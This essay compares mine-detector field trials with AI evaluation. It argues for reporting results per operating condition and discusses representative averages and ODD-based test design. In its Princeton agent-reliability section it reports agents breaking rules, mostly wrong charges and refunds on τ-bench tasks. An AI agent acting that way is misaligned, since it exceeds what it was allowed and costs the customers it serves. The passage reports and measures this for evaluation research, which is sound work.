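# Mapping AI competence across operating conditions before deployment

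## What a detection trial measures

An evaluation of an AI system is a test, or set of tests, of how well it does some kind of work. Organisations use evaluations to judge whether a system is good enough to deploy, and they usually see an average score. That average can be high even if the system fails in particular conditions, such as in one language or on very long documents. An operating condition is any feature of the situation that can change how well the system performs. Mapping competence across operating conditions means measuring performance in such conditions separately before deployment.

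Humanitarian mine clearance has a similar problem. Its main tool is the hand-held metal detector, and whether a detector finds a mine depends on the soil, the mine, its depth and the person holding the detector. Since the mid-1990s the field has run trials that vary these things and count the finds and misses. Because the task is physical, it is fairly easy to see what affects a test score, although the analogy with AI evaluation fails in places.

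### How a metal detector works

In *Metal detector handbook for humanitarian demining*, Guelle, Smith and colleagues (2003) describe how a metal detector works. When the operator switches it on, current runs through a coil of wire in the search head. The current flows in pulses or in a smooth wave, repeating between about 1,000 and 50,000 times a second, and produces a magnetic field that changes just as fast. The changing field drives small "eddy currents" in any metal it reaches. These currents produce their own magnetic field, which induces a voltage in the coil. When that voltage passes a threshold, the detector sounds an alarm.

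The instrument detects metal, not explosive. In many mines the only metal is a firing pin and a tiny detonator case, and deminers often investigate hundreds of signals from scrap before they reach a mine. The metal's shape and orientation affect how easily it is detected, as well as its weight. A gram of aluminium foil lying flat under the coil is much easier to detect than a gram formed into a thin upright pin, because eddy currents circulate more easily in the foil.

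Depth matters because the signal weakens quickly with distance. Gaal (2007), in *Trial Design for Testing and Evaluation in Humanitarian Mine Clearance*, considers a small metal object directly below a circular coil. If the coil has radius R and the object lies at distance d, the outgoing field at the object is proportional to 1/(R² + d²)^(3/2). The returning signal weakens by the same factor again, so the voltage in the coil is proportional to 1/(R² + d²)³. With a coil of 10 cm radius, a common size, moving the object from 5 cm to 10 cm below it cuts the voltage to about a quarter, and moving it to 20 cm cuts the voltage to a sixty-fourth of its value at 5 cm. Most detectors find a PMA-2, a small mine with very little metal, at about 10 cm in air, and a metal-cased anti-vehicle mine at more than 50 cm. A few centimetres of extra earth can determine whether a detector finds a PMA-2.

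Some soils contain iron minerals that magnetise in the detector's field and produce a returning field even when no metal is present. A handful of such soil has only a weak effect, but soil fills all the space under the search head, while the metal in a mine may be a few millimetres across. Over this ground the detector sounds constantly unless the operator lowers the sensitivity, and then the faint signal of a low-metal mine may not reach the threshold. Most modern detectors have ground compensation. The operator holds the head over a patch of ground without metal, and the circuit records the soil's signal and then filters out signals like it. This helps a good deal, but Gaal knew of no detector whose compensation left its sensitivity to metal intact.

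It is also hard to tell from a meter reading how badly a soil will disturb a detector. *Humanitarian Mine Action* (2003), the field's testing guideline from the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN), sorts soils into four classes by how strongly they magnetise. It adds that a soil with a lower reading can disturb a detector more, since some detectors respond to how magnetisation changes with the field's frequency. Gaal measured one such soil, a bauxite soil from near Obrovac in Croatia, which falls into the second-mildest class by its meter reading but which Gaal counts among the highly uncooperative soils.

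### The blind trial

To prepare a trial, testers choose soil like that of the area to be cleared, mark out lanes with a search strip one metre wide, and remove all the metal they can find. Then they bury targets, which are disarmed mines or metal parts that imitate them, at depths from flush with the surface to 20 cm. CEN asks for at least 28 targets in each soil, with at least seven identical ones at the same depth and all targets at least half a metre apart. The testers mix types and depths at random along the lane, record every position, and rake the surface so that disturbed earth doesn't reveal the targets.

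Operators search the lane without knowing where the targets are. When an operator judges that the detector has found something, they place a non-metallic marker at the object's apparent centre. Testers later measure the markers' positions. At least three operators, and preferably six, should use each type of detector, and each operator should repeat the search. Operators change direction between passes and do not watch one another, to keep them from relying on remembered marker positions.

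Yvinec, in *Testing and Evaluating Results of Research in Mine Action*, also recommends making trials double-blind, so that nobody in contact with the operator knows the answers either. The ADE 651 is an extreme example of why this matters. It was a swivelling antenna on a handle that, according to its seller, pointed towards explosives or drugs at a great distance. In 2010 the Royal Military Academy of Belgium tested a version of it on 26 hidden samples of cannabis and 40 of paper. The operator reported drugs in 10 of the cannabis samples (38%) and 14 of the paper ones (35%). The device gave a positive result about as often when there was nothing to find, but a buyer who saw only the cannabis figure might have taken it for a weak detector. A British court convicted the seller of fraud in 2013.

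Markers rarely land exactly on a target, so testers need a rule for what counts as a detection. They draw a circle, called a "halo", around each target. Under the CEN guideline, its radius is 100 mm plus half the widest horizontal extent of the target's metal, so a mine whose metal measures 2 cm across has a halo radius of 11 cm. A marker inside a halo is a detection, a marker outside every halo is a false alarm, and a halo with no marker is a miss.

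The halo radius is set by convention, and changing it changes the score. In a 2009 trial, operators found between 50% and 90% of the targets, depending on the soil. When analysts doubled the radius, the share rose above 90% for most of the detectors, although the detectors and operators had not changed. Yvinec leaves the reason open. The operators may have found the mines but placed their markers carelessly, or the lanes may have held so many markers that the wider halos caught some by luck.

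Partly for this reason, Yvinec distinguishes the share of targets found from the probability of detection (POD). The share is a count, which the testers know exactly once they have fixed the halo. The POD is the chance that a detector and its operator find a target in stated conditions, including targets not buried for the trial. Nobody can observe it directly. If operators find 21 of 28 targets, the share is exactly 75% and the POD is probably near 75%, but how near depends largely on the number of targets.

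The false alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the area of lane outside the halos, in alarms per square metre. Gaal plots it together with the detection rate. Both are needed because an operator who laid a marker every few centimetres would find every mine in the lane, but the markers would not help anyone locate the mines.

Under CEN's guideline, testers report finds, misses and false alarms for each combination of target, depth and soil. Each combination of these operating conditions is called a cell. For example, a PMA-2 mine at 10 cm in bauxite and the same mine at 5 cm in bauxite are two different cells. A POD curve plots the probability of detection (POD) against depth for one type of mine in one soil.

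A POD figure can badly mislead when applied outside its cell. Yvinec recounts that in 2007 a report surprised the mine-clearance community because most of the metal detectors in it scored well below 100%, which contradicted users' daily experience. The testers had wanted to rank the detectors, so they buried mines at extreme depths where even good models would sometimes fail. Gaal gives the same reason for low scores in a 2003 German trial, along with time pressure, two days of training for four unfamiliar models, and the absence of danger, which made operators less alert. Such figures can be used to compare detectors in hard conditions, but they were not meant to estimate how many mines a clearance team leaves behind.

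Suppose a clearance organisation requires a POD of at least 95%. A detector's performance envelope is the set of conditions in which trials have shown that it meets this requirement. Its operational design domain (ODD), a term from automated driving, is the set of conditions for which the maker specifies it, whether or not anyone has tested it there. CEN's guideline asks manufacturers to state the limits of the soil properties on which their detector will function. Those limits are part of an ODD, though the guideline doesn't use the term. For conditions inside the ODD but outside the performance envelope, the buyer has the maker's specification but no trial results showing that the detector meets the requirement.

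### Three sources of reliability

Gaal describes the reliability of a mine detection system, R, as a function of three factors:

R = f(IC, AP, HF)

IC is the intrinsic capability, the upper limit set by the physics and the electronics. AP stands for the factors of application, such as soil and weather, which generally reduce reliability below that limit. HF is the human factor, which reduces it further. Gaal offers the formula as a compact description, not for calculation, because the factors can interact in complicated ways. For instance, a noisy soil weakens the signal and also makes it harder for the operator to judge.

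Different tests measure different parts of this. In the simplest one, the tester knows where the target is and measures the greatest height above it at which the detector still sounds. In air, this test comes close to measuring intrinsic capability. Testing in soil adds one factor of application, and only the blind trial includes most of the operator's contribution.

Even simple measurements vary a good deal. Guelle and colleagues report on an international pilot project that began testing 29 detector models in the late 1990s. Setting a detector up again could change the distance at which it found a given target by up to 8 cm, and moisture on the search head could shorten that distance by up to 11 cm. These changes are large compared with the distance at which a detector finds a PMA-2, which is about 10 cm. Gaal traced part of the variation in measurements made in Croatia in 2005 to the operators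 and the set-up, but could not separate changes in an operator's judgement from instability in the device, because a person had always set it up and used it.

### Who wrote the test standards

Deminers have used metal detectors since the Second World War, but nobody proposed an international standard for testing them until 2003. Before that, each trial followed its own method, and groups elsewhere could make little use of the results. The pilot project was meant to improve on this, but its trials took 21 months and publication took another eight. By then a new generation of detectors was on sale.

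The International Test and Evaluation Program for Humanitarian Demining (ITEP), which develops tests for demining equipment, then asked the European Commission's Joint Research Centre to start a workshop under CEN. Manufacturers, research institutions, demining engineers and charities from 14 countries took part, and in May 2003 they approved the guideline, CWA 14747. A CWA, or CEN Workshop Agreement, ranks below a formal European standard. The guideline specifies what testers should count but, as Gaal points out, not how to present the counts or attach a level of confidence to them. In 2008, a workshop chaired by the Belgian academy produced a second part, which covers how soil affects metal detectors and ground-penetrating radar and includes rough checks that deminers can make in the field.

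By 2017, according to Yvinec, the two parts had been renamed T&E Protocol 14747-1 and 14747-2 and were available with the International Mine Action Standards, the United Nations' rules for the field. Many ITEP trial reports were still public on the website of the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining.

### The average in an AI evaluation

The closest AI equivalent of a test lane is a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The system attempts every task, and the headline result is usually the share it gets right. The tasks correspond to the buried targets and the scoring rule to the halo. Keeping the answers out of the system's training data serves the same purpose as blinding. Like the share of targets found in a detection trial, a benchmark score is exact for the tasks in the collection but only an estimate for other tasks of the same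 kind.

In a hypothetical benchmark for a customer-service assistant, 900 questions are in English and 100 are in Amharic. The assistant answers 95% of the English questions correctly and 50% of the Amharic ones, so its overall score is 90.5%. A company that receives half its questions in each language should expect the same assistant to answer about 72.5% correctly. The overall score therefore depends on the mix of conditions as well as on the system. These conditions include language, input length, kind of task and how users phrase their requests.

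The comparison with mine detection has limits. The designer of a detector trial knows from physics to vary soil, metal and depth, and can predict that the signal will fall steadily as depth grows. No equally strong theory identifies the conditions that affect a language model's performance, and a model does not always fail on the tasks that people find hard. The human factor also differs, because in Gaal's model the operator can only lose some of what the sensor could have found, whereas a careful user of an AI system may catch its mistakes and get better results than the system alone.

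A deployer also needs to know more than the average result, and evaluators differ on how to provide this information. Some report results for each condition, while others prefer an average that weights each condition by how often it occurs in use. A third group would predict success on each task, and a fourth puts most trust in a check at the place where the system will work.

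## The case for reporting each condition separately

A clearance team works in one place at a time, and it needs to know how often a detector will find the few types of mine laid there in the local soil. It can't learn this from an average over other soils and other mines. Gaal writes that buyers are usually in this position, that they want results for each soil and each target separately, and that they should base the final choice on tests with the mines that threaten the area.

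Separate results also let a buyer work out the average for any mix of conditions, which a single average doesn't allow. Suppose a detector finds 70% of the targets in a trial with equal numbers in two soils. It may have found 70% in both, or 95% in one and 45% in the other. A buyer who has both figures can weight them to suit any mix of the two soils, including an area that contains only the second. The buyer can't tell from the 70% alone whether that area is dangerous.

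### Four detectors in three Croatian soils

In July 2003, testers at Benkovac in Croatia ran a blind trial of four metal detector models in each of three soils. Gaal, who reports the results, identifies the models only as U, X, Y and Z. The site had eight lanes, each 30 m long. Some held clay from near Sisak, a "cooperative" soil that hardly disturbs a metal detector. Others held bauxite soil from near Obrovac, or Benkovac's own soil, a bauxite mixed with limestone. Meter readings showed that both bauxite soils magnetise more than ten times as strongly as the clay.

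Every lane held the same 32 targets at the same depths, from the surface down to 20 cm. The PMA-2, for example, lay at 0, 5, 10, 13 and 20 cm in each lane. In a German trial two months earlier, the lanes had differed in both targets and soil, so either could have caused a poor result in one lane.

Eight employees of Croatian demining organisations operated the detectors after two days of training. They searched at maximum sensitivity and at a lower setting that could only just detect a 16 mm steel ball buried 11 to 13 cm deep, depending on the soil. Tuning the different models of detector to the same ball made them perform more alike, so Gaal compares them only at maximum sensitivity.

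Detector Y did clearly worst when the results for all soils and targets were combined. Operators found far fewer targets and raised many more false alarms with it than with the other models. Gaal then analysed the soils separately and found that Y was comparable with the other three detectors in the Sisak clay but had serious difficulty in the two bauxite soils.

A team clearing clay like Sisak's might have rejected Y on the overall result because of a weakness it would never encounter. A team working in bauxite would have been right to reject Y but would have underestimated the problem, since the good results in clay raised the average. The average misstated the size of Y's disadvantage in every soil, though it did not put the best detector last, since Gaal doesn't report that Y beat the others in any soil.

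Results for a single type of mine revealed a problem with the better detectors too. For the PMA-2 in Obrovac soil, the POD of U, X and Z fell to 0.5 at about 7 cm, and the POD of Y was below 0.5 at every depth, even at the surface. A team that expected PMA-2 mines at 10 cm in such soil would have had reason to doubt all four models. As with other trials of this kind, these figures do not estimate how many mines deminers miss in the field. Some of Y's disadvantage may also come from its operators, because only four of the eight operators used each model in Obrovac soil.

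### How a POD curve works

The testers buried the PMA-2 at five depths, but a mine can lie at any depth. A POD curve fills the gaps by assuming a shape. Gaal uses a logistic curve, which keeps the POD between 0 and 1 however deep the mine is. The method first converts the probability of detection, p, into a quantity η that has no limits:

η = ln(p / (1 − p))

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds, which means the chance of a find divided by the chance of a miss. When p is 0.5 the odds are 1 and η is 0. The model assumes that η changes in a straight line with depth h:

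η = β₀ + β₁h

Converting η back to a probability gives p = 1 / (1 + e^(−η)). Plotted against depth, p follows an S-shaped curve that starts near 1 for shallow mines, falls most steeply where p is 0.5, and flattens near 0. A program chooses the values of β₀ and β₁ that make the observed finds and misses most probable. Further terms in the equation can shift the curve for each detector, soil or type of mine.

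Suppose β₀ is 3.5 and β₁ is −0.5 per centimetre. The POD is then 0.97 at the surface, 0.88 at 3 cm, 0.50 at 7 cm and 0.18 at 10 cm. Each extra centimetre of depth multiplies the odds of detection by about 0.61.

Testers can avoid assuming a shape for the curve by counting the finds at each tested depth separately. This is safer if the assumed shape would be wrong, but the results are less precise and give no information about the depths in between.

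The logistic curve can also fit badly when a trial uses too few depths. In a second Benkovac trial, in May 2005, the testers buried PMA-2 mines only at 0, 5 and 10 cm. With detector U in Obrovac soil, the operators found every mine at the surface and none at 10 cm, so only the results at 5 cm helped to estimate how steeply the curve fell. The fitted curve was too uncertain to use. Gaal recommends burying targets at steps of about 1 cm.

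Yvinec gives an example, based on a real case, of a fitted curve that cannot be right. Operators searched with a metal detector, then checked each alarm with ground-penetrating radar, which sends radio waves into the soil and records their reflections. The radar could therefore reject a find but never add one. At 15 and 20 cm, it confirmed every target that the metal detector had found. Yet after smoothing, the radar's curve lay above the metal detector's at depths greater than 15 cm, which would mean that the radar had confirmed mines nobody had detected. A reader who saw only the curves might have bought the radar for deep mines, but could have avoided that mistake by seeing the counts, which covered ten targets at each depth.

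### Predicting the curve from detection heights

A blind trial takes a lot of time and money. Gaal shows how to estimate a POD curve from a quicker measurement, the maximum detection height. This is the greatest height above a known target at which the detector still sounds. Repeating the measurement with the same detector, mine and soil gives somewhat different heights.

Suppose the measured heights follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean m and standard deviation s. On any one occasion, the detector finds a mine at depth h if its detection height on that occasion is greater than h. The chance of this is:

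POD(h) = Φ((m − h)/s)

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean. If m is 8 cm and s is 2 cm, a mine at 6 cm is one standard deviation shallower than the mean detection depth, so its POD is Φ(1), or 0.84. The POD is 0.50 at 8 cm and 0.16 at 10 cm.

The formula also gives the greatest depth at which a detector meets a requirement. For a POD of 0.95, that depth is m − 1.645s, or 4.7 cm in this example. A second detector with a greater mean height of 9 cm but a standard deviation of 4 cm would meet the requirement only down to 2.4 cm. At a depth of 3 cm, the first detector would miss about 0.6% of the mines and the second about 7%. Most mines lie close to the surface, so the first detector is probably the safer choice despite its lower mean height. Gaal warns buyers about such cases, where a single average can favour the wrong detector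 even for one mine in one soil.

Gaal checked the formula against the blind trial of May 2005. For the PMA-2 in Obrovac soil, the predicted curves agreed well with the trial's, though the trial's curves reached 0.5 at a shallower depth and fell less steeply, as Gaal had expected. Operators who don't know where a mine lies rarely pass the centre of the coil exactly over it, and differences in soil and marker placement add variation.

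In Sisak clay, two of the four detectors did better in the trial than the formula predicted. Gaal suggests this was mainly because the testers had measured the heights with an imitation PMA-2 that is slightly harder to detect than the real mine. Gaal concludes that the heights indicate the best performance a detector could achieve in a blind trial. Testers can use them to discard weak detectors beforehand, but they don't measure the false alarm rate.

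### Soil and scoring in the 2009 trial

In the 2009 trial that ITEP ran in Germany, the share of targets found ranged from 0.5 in laterite, an iron-rich tropical soil, to 0.9 in humus, according to Yvinec.

Takahashi, Preetz and Igel (2013), in *Influence of Soil Properties on the Performance of Metal Detectors and GPR*, examined why the soils differed. The trial had used laterite, two humus soils, and sand mixed with the iron mineral magnetite. They measured the soils' magnetic and electrical properties and ranked the soils by how much each should disturb a metal detector. The results, averaged over all the metal detectors, followed this ranking, with the POD falling and the false alarm rate rising from the easiest soil to the hardest.

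This agreement makes separate results more useful, because a clearance team can measure its own soil before work starts and find the trial result from the most similar soil. Separate results would help much less if the team could not tell which kind of soil it had.

The difficulty of a soil also depends on the instrument. In the magnetic sand, continuous-wave detectors gave more false alarms than pulse detectors. The sand magnetises strongly, but about equally at all frequencies, and pulse detectors respond more to differences between frequencies. A stony humus soil was the easiest for metal detectors, but the researchers rated it the hardest for ground-penetrating radar because its electrical properties vary so much from place to place. An average over the four soils would not help a team decide which instrument to use in each soil.

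These results also depend on the size of the halo. Doubling it raised the share of mines found to above 0.9 for most detectors, either because operators had marked mines inaccurately or because the wider halos caught stray markers by chance.

A rough calculation suggests that luck was not the main cause. Doubling the halo radius of a small mine from 11 to 22 cm adds a ring of about 0.11 square metres. In Takahashi and colleagues' averages, false alarms stay below two per square metre in every soil. If two stray markers per square metre fell at random, about one missed mine in five would gain a marker, and a detection share of 0.5 would rise to about 0.6. Inaccurate marking would have to explain most of a rise to 0.9.

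If operators in laterite detect most of the mines but mark them inaccurately, better training in locating a signal may help more than a more sensitive detector. The halo can also change how detectors compare. In Gaal's 2005 data for the PMA-2 in Obrovac soil, widening the halo radius from 10 to 13 cm changed the results of two detectors and left the other two unchanged. A figure for one soil is therefore hard to interpret without the false alarm rate and the halo used.

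### The case against aggregate scores in AI

Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) made an early and influential case for separate results in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*. They argued that an aggregate score, such as the percentage of correct answers over a whole benchmark, makes it hard to predict how a system will perform in a particular situation. One of their examples is a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. A later breakdown found that it misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and only 0.8% of men with lighter skin. Testing the same system only on light-skinned faces would raise its score sharply without making the system any better.

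Burnell and colleagues also object that averages combine unlike tasks. BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 tasks for language models, includes one on understanding sports and another on causal reasoning. A simple average gives both the same weight, whatever the model will be used for. A company that wants a model for analysing accidents presumably cares much more about causal reasoning.

Breaking results down by condition can also show that a system depends on incidental features of the test data. One image classifier was very good at telling ships from horses, but it relied on the pictures' backgrounds and on watermarks naming their source, clues it would lose in ordinary use. An overall score can hide specific failures too. An AI system for breast cancer screening did better overall than six radiologists, yet it missed several cancers that all six had detected, and the researchers could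 not easily explain why. These misses give hospitals a reason to consider using the system together with radiologists.

Burnell and colleagues recommend that evaluators break down results by any feature that theory or earlier evidence links to performance. Benchmark designers should vary those features systematically and label every test item with them, and evaluators should publish each item's result with its labels. The Benkovac testers similarly buried the same targets at the same depths in every soil. Many AI benchmarks instead use a random sample of a large dataset, and that sample may contain very few items from a condition that matters to a particular user.

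### The Princeton study of AI agents

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) applied a similar argument to AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as searching the web or changing a booking. The Princeton University researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026.

The researchers used tasks from two benchmarks. From GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, they took 165 tasks at three levels of difficulty, which require web browsing, working with files and multi-step reasoning. From τ-bench, which simulates customer service, they took the airline tasks, in which agents change bookings and issue refunds. Others had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the main analysis uses the remaining 26. The testers at Benkovac similarly abandoned one of their test lanes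 because they could not clear it of scrap metal.

Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then changed one thing at a time. They reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, or changed details of the data format, such as how dates appear. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. A language model checked the record of each attempt for rule violations.

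From these runs they calculated twelve metrics in four groups:

| Group | What the metrics cover | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, use similar actions in a similar order, and cost about the same | Outcomes often differ between attempts, even for recent models |
| Robustness | How much accuracy falls when tools fail, data formats change or instructions have different wording | Most models cope well with faults and format changes, but some are sensitive to wording |
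| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success rate and is higher for its successes than for its failures | The match has improved, but on GAIA recent models are no better at telling their successes from their failures |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks the rules, and how serious the violations are | Recent leading models break fewer rules; on τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds remain the most common violation |

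Only some of these metrics compare operating conditions. Each robustness metric compares accuracy under changed conditions with accuracy under the original ones. Outcome consistency measures how much results agree across repeated attempts in the same condition, but it still affects how useful a map of conditions can be. If p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the task scores (2p − 1)², and the researchers average the scores over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0.

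Two hypothetical agents both succeed in 60% of attempts. The first always completes the same 60% of the tasks and always fails the others, so its consistency is 1. The second succeeds in 60% of its attempts at every task, and its consistency is 0.04. If the tasks the first agent fails share a recognisable feature, such as the need to read a spreadsheet, a deployer can avoid assigning it those tasks. The second agent has no weak condition to avoid, and separating its results by task would show the same 60% for each one.

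*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) is a Princeton University research group's response to draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. The group points out that one successful attempt may be luck, and recommends that evaluators publish the variation between runs and the effect of changed conditions alongside accuracy.

Consistency and robustness scores can mislead a reader who doesn't also see accuracy. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku*, an entry in the study's online tracker, reports that the oldest model in the group succeeded only 20.5% of the time on the corrected τ-bench tasks, yet scored 0.761 for outcome consistency and a perfect 1.000 for robustness to rewording. This is partly because an agent that nearly always fails is consistent and has few successes to lose when tasks are reworded. The robustness score is also capped at 1, so it doesn't show any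 improvement under the changed conditions. A deployer therefore needs the success rate in each condition as well as the ratio between conditions.

The effect of rewording instructions differed between the two benchmarks. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but similar rewording on GAIA caused marked drops for several models. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's airline tasks allow only a few sensible actions, which limits the damage from a small misunderstanding. In an open web search, the same misunderstanding can send the agent in the wrong direction from the start. A company could therefore test an agent's sensitivity to wording on structured tasks, find little, and discover the problem later on open ones.

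All models were also less accurate on harder GAIA tasks, and the gap between the strongest and weakest models was much wider at the hardest level. A deployer may therefore gain much more from the stronger model if its tasks are hard than if they are easy.

The researchers also calculate an overall reliability score, the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Over 24 months of model releases, this score rose only slightly, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The researchers leave safety out of the average because 99 safe runs could hide one catastrophic action, and they advise deployers to check the individual metrics that matter for their own use. They therefore accept a summary score as long as it isn't used alone.

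No model in the study by Rabanser and colleagues was close to perfectly accurate on these tasks, and two models with equal accuracy could still fail in very different ways. The researchers accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be consistent and robust, so separate reporting would be unnecessary for such an agent. The study's limits matter more to a deployer. It covers two benchmarks, with one software set-up for running the agents on each, and a language model judged the safety violations. The results are good evidence that accuracy leaves out important differences, but they can't show how an agent will perform on a particular company's tasks.

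### The danger of reading too much into a breakdown

The most obvious objection to separate results is that each one is based on fewer tests. If evaluators divide the same data in enough ways, some groups will look weak by chance. A company might then reject a good system, or spend months correcting a weakness that doesn't exist. In the Benkovac trial, for example, the results for the PMA-2 in Obrovac soil are based on about one eighteenth as many chances to find a target as the overall results, so they are considerably less certain.

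Burnell and colleagues recognise the danger and recommend using a large and varied set of test items, choosing the important features before the analysis where possible, and applying a statistical correction when making many comparisons. They also admit that labelling every item takes a lot of work, and say evaluators should weigh that work against the harm a failure could do.

By these standards, the evidence that detector Y is weak in bauxite is fairly convincing. The testers set out to compare soils and chose the targets before they saw any results. Physics gives a reason to expect trouble in strongly magnetic soil, and Y had serious difficulty in both soils of that kind. A similar gap found by searching through dozens of possible groupings would deserve much less trust.

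Some of the Princeton breakdowns are harder to interpret. The researchers thought that outcomes might vary most on GAIA tasks of medium difficulty, since models would nearly always succeed on easy tasks and nearly always fail on hard ones. Instead, some models became steadily more consistent as tasks grew harder, and others steadily less so. The researchers plausibly explain the first group by suggesting that a model with low accuracy fails repeatedly on the same tasks. But chance could also produce different patterns in different models, so a deployer should want new tests before choosing a model on this basis.

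Combining the groups gives a more precise estimate of the average, but a company that will use an assistant only in Amharic learns little from an average over mostly English questions. If the benchmark contains only ten Amharic questions, a separate line in the report with that number and the wide margin of error shows the company that it needs more tests. With only an overall score, the company may be confident for no good reason.

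If researchers published the result on every item, others could check whether the same group did badly with another model or on new data, which would help separate real weaknesses from chance ones. Such reporting was rare when Burnell and colleagues wrote. They cite a 2018 analysis that found only 4% of papers at leading AI conferences fully reported their evaluation results.

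## The case for one representative average

A company with separate results for English and Amharic questions still has to decide whether to deploy its assistant, and a single number can make that decision easier. On this view, each condition should appear in the test as often as it will occur in practice, and the evaluator should report one success rate with a margin of error. A customer who hears that a system is 99.9% accurate will probably expect about one in a thousand of their own cases to go wrong, and only an average that is representative in this way justifies that expectation.

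### When an average is enough

Suppose a share w of the tasks falls in each condition, the system's error rate there is e, and every error costs the same amount, L. Adding up over all conditions, the expected loss per task is:

Σ w × e × L = L × Σ w × e = L × (1 − A)

The expected loss per task, L × (1 − A), depends on the error rates in the separate conditions only through the representative average, A. Two systems with the same A therefore cause the same expected loss, however unevenly their errors are spread. If the alternative, such as having staff do the work, costs K per task, the deployer should use the system when L × (1 − A) is less than K.

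The hypothetical assistant answers 95% of English questions and 50% of Amharic ones correctly. If an error costs €10 and a correct answer from staff costs €2, the assistant is cheaper than staff only if its average accuracy is above 80%. If one question in ten is in Amharic, its average is 90.5% and its expected loss is €0.95 per question, so the company should use it. If half the questions are in Amharic, the expected loss is €2.75 and staff are cheaper. The company therefore has to know the mix of conditions, and the mix has to stay roughly the same after deployment.

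The cost of an error must also be the same in every condition, or L can't be factored out of the sum. The company must also be unable to treat the conditions differently. If it can send the Amharic questions to staff and leave the English ones to the assistant, the cost with an even mix falls to €1.25 per question, which is lower than if either handled all the questions. The company needs both success rates to find that option.

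Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, reaches similar conclusions with an economic model. In the model, an AI system has the right answers at scattered points along a line of tasks and estimates the answers in between, so its expected error is largest in the middle of wide gaps between those points. Users who can't tell whether their task falls in a gap should adopt the system if its average error, weighted by use, is below what they can tolerate. Such users could include an organisation that tells its staff to use a tool by default, or one for which checking each answer would cost too much.

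Gans also shows how a badly weighted average can mislead users. Suppose a bridge has one span of 2 metres and one of 8 metres, and longer spans are more dangerous. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing spends 80% of the distance on the long one, so the average they experience is 6.8 metres. Someone who can accept an average of up to 6 metres would wrongly judge the bridge safe from the 5-metre figure. If the known points are scattered at random, a benchmark that counts every gap equally gives half the average error that users meet. This discrepancy depends on how the points are spaced, and would disappear if they were evenly spaced.

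The model can also be used to estimate the value of treating tasks differently. When a user who can't tell tasks apart would just break even, a user who could see each task's expected error would use the system for about 61% of tasks. By Gans's formulas, that user's average gain per task would be about a third of the value of an error-free answer. Real users have less reliable information, so they would gain less.

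### Two testers, two results

In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) gives an example of two competent testers who disagree. A developer promises a German customer that a classifier will label at least 90% of pictures of dogs and cats correctly. The classifier is right on 85% of dogs and 95% of cats. One tester uses pictures of 100 dogs and 900 cats and reports 94% accuracy. The other uses pictures of 900 dogs and 100 cats and reports 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, and with that mix the accuracy is 90.7%.

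The first tester would overstate the accuracy, and the second would reject a classifier that performs as promised. Both counted correctly, but testing more pictures in the same proportions would only make each more confident of the wrong figure.

The 90.7% is also reliable only if the assumed ratio of cats to dogs is right. The promise holds as long as no more than half the pictures show dogs. A street camera might well see more dogs than cats, since owners walk their dogs and many cats stay indoors. The tester needs to know how often each animal appears in the customer's pictures, which a national count of pets may not reflect.

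### Building a representative test

When a system's inputs are only dogs and cats, a single ratio describes how often each occurs. Wiesbrock's main example is more complex: a system that detects obstacles on railway lines, where weather, track, signals and traffic all vary. The method attaches probabilities to an ontology, a structured description of the things that can occur in the operational design domain (ODD).

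The tester first lists the entities and their attributes. Weather, for instance, has a wind speed, which may be classed as strong, moderate, weak or calm. Choosing one class for every attribute defines a cell. Wiesbrock also gives a rule for when to stop subdividing, based on how evenly failures are spread within a cell.

Next, the tester records the marginal frequency of each class, which is how often it occurs overall, ignoring the other attributes. Weather records show how often it rains heavily in Germany, and a railway institute may know what share of lines carry freight. For wind, the tester can enter a standard statistical curve, and a program uses it to calculate the frequency of each class. If the tester later moves the boundary between weak and moderate wind, the program recalculates the frequencies.

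Marginal frequencies aren't enough, because attributes depend on one another. Ten attributes with four classes each already make over a million combinations, too many to specify by hand. Wiesbrock's testers instead state simple rules, for example that it doesn't snow in warm weather or that high-speed lines have gentler curves. An algorithm then searches for probabilities that match every marginal frequency and follow the rules as closely as possible.

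Suppose it snows on 10% of days and 30% of days are cold. If the two were independent, 7% of days would be snowy and warm. The rule against warm snow moves all the snow to cold days, so 10% of days are cold with snow, 20% are cold without snow and 70% are warm without snow. The overall shares of snowy and cold days stay the same. For looser relationships, such as the one between temperature and time of day, the tester can add a setting for random variation.

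A program then draws test cases at random from these probabilities. It picks the type of line before the curves, because the curves depend on the line. It also turns each class into an exact value, so a "fast" vehicle (50 to 150 km/h) might get a speed of 87 km/h. A simulator can turn each test case into images for the detector.

The last step is a rule for ending the test. For rare failures, the number of test cases n should satisfy:

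n ≥ (z/d)² × p

Here p is the measured failure rate, d is the margin of error the tester will accept, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The system passes if p is below the permitted failure rate minus d. If the customer permits failures in 2% of cases and the tester accepts a margin of 0.5 percentage points, a measured failure rate of 1% requires about 1,540 cases. The system passes because 1% is below the 1.5% threshold. Wiesbrock gives a second formula for testers who want to set separate limits on the risks of wrongly passing and wrongly failing a system.

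The margin of error covers only random sampling error, not mistakes in the frequencies, conditions missing from the ontology, or differences between simulated and real images. Wiesbrock demonstrates the modelling in detail but leaves a thorough trial on a concrete AI system and a comparison with conventional methods to later work.

### The objection to combinatorial testing

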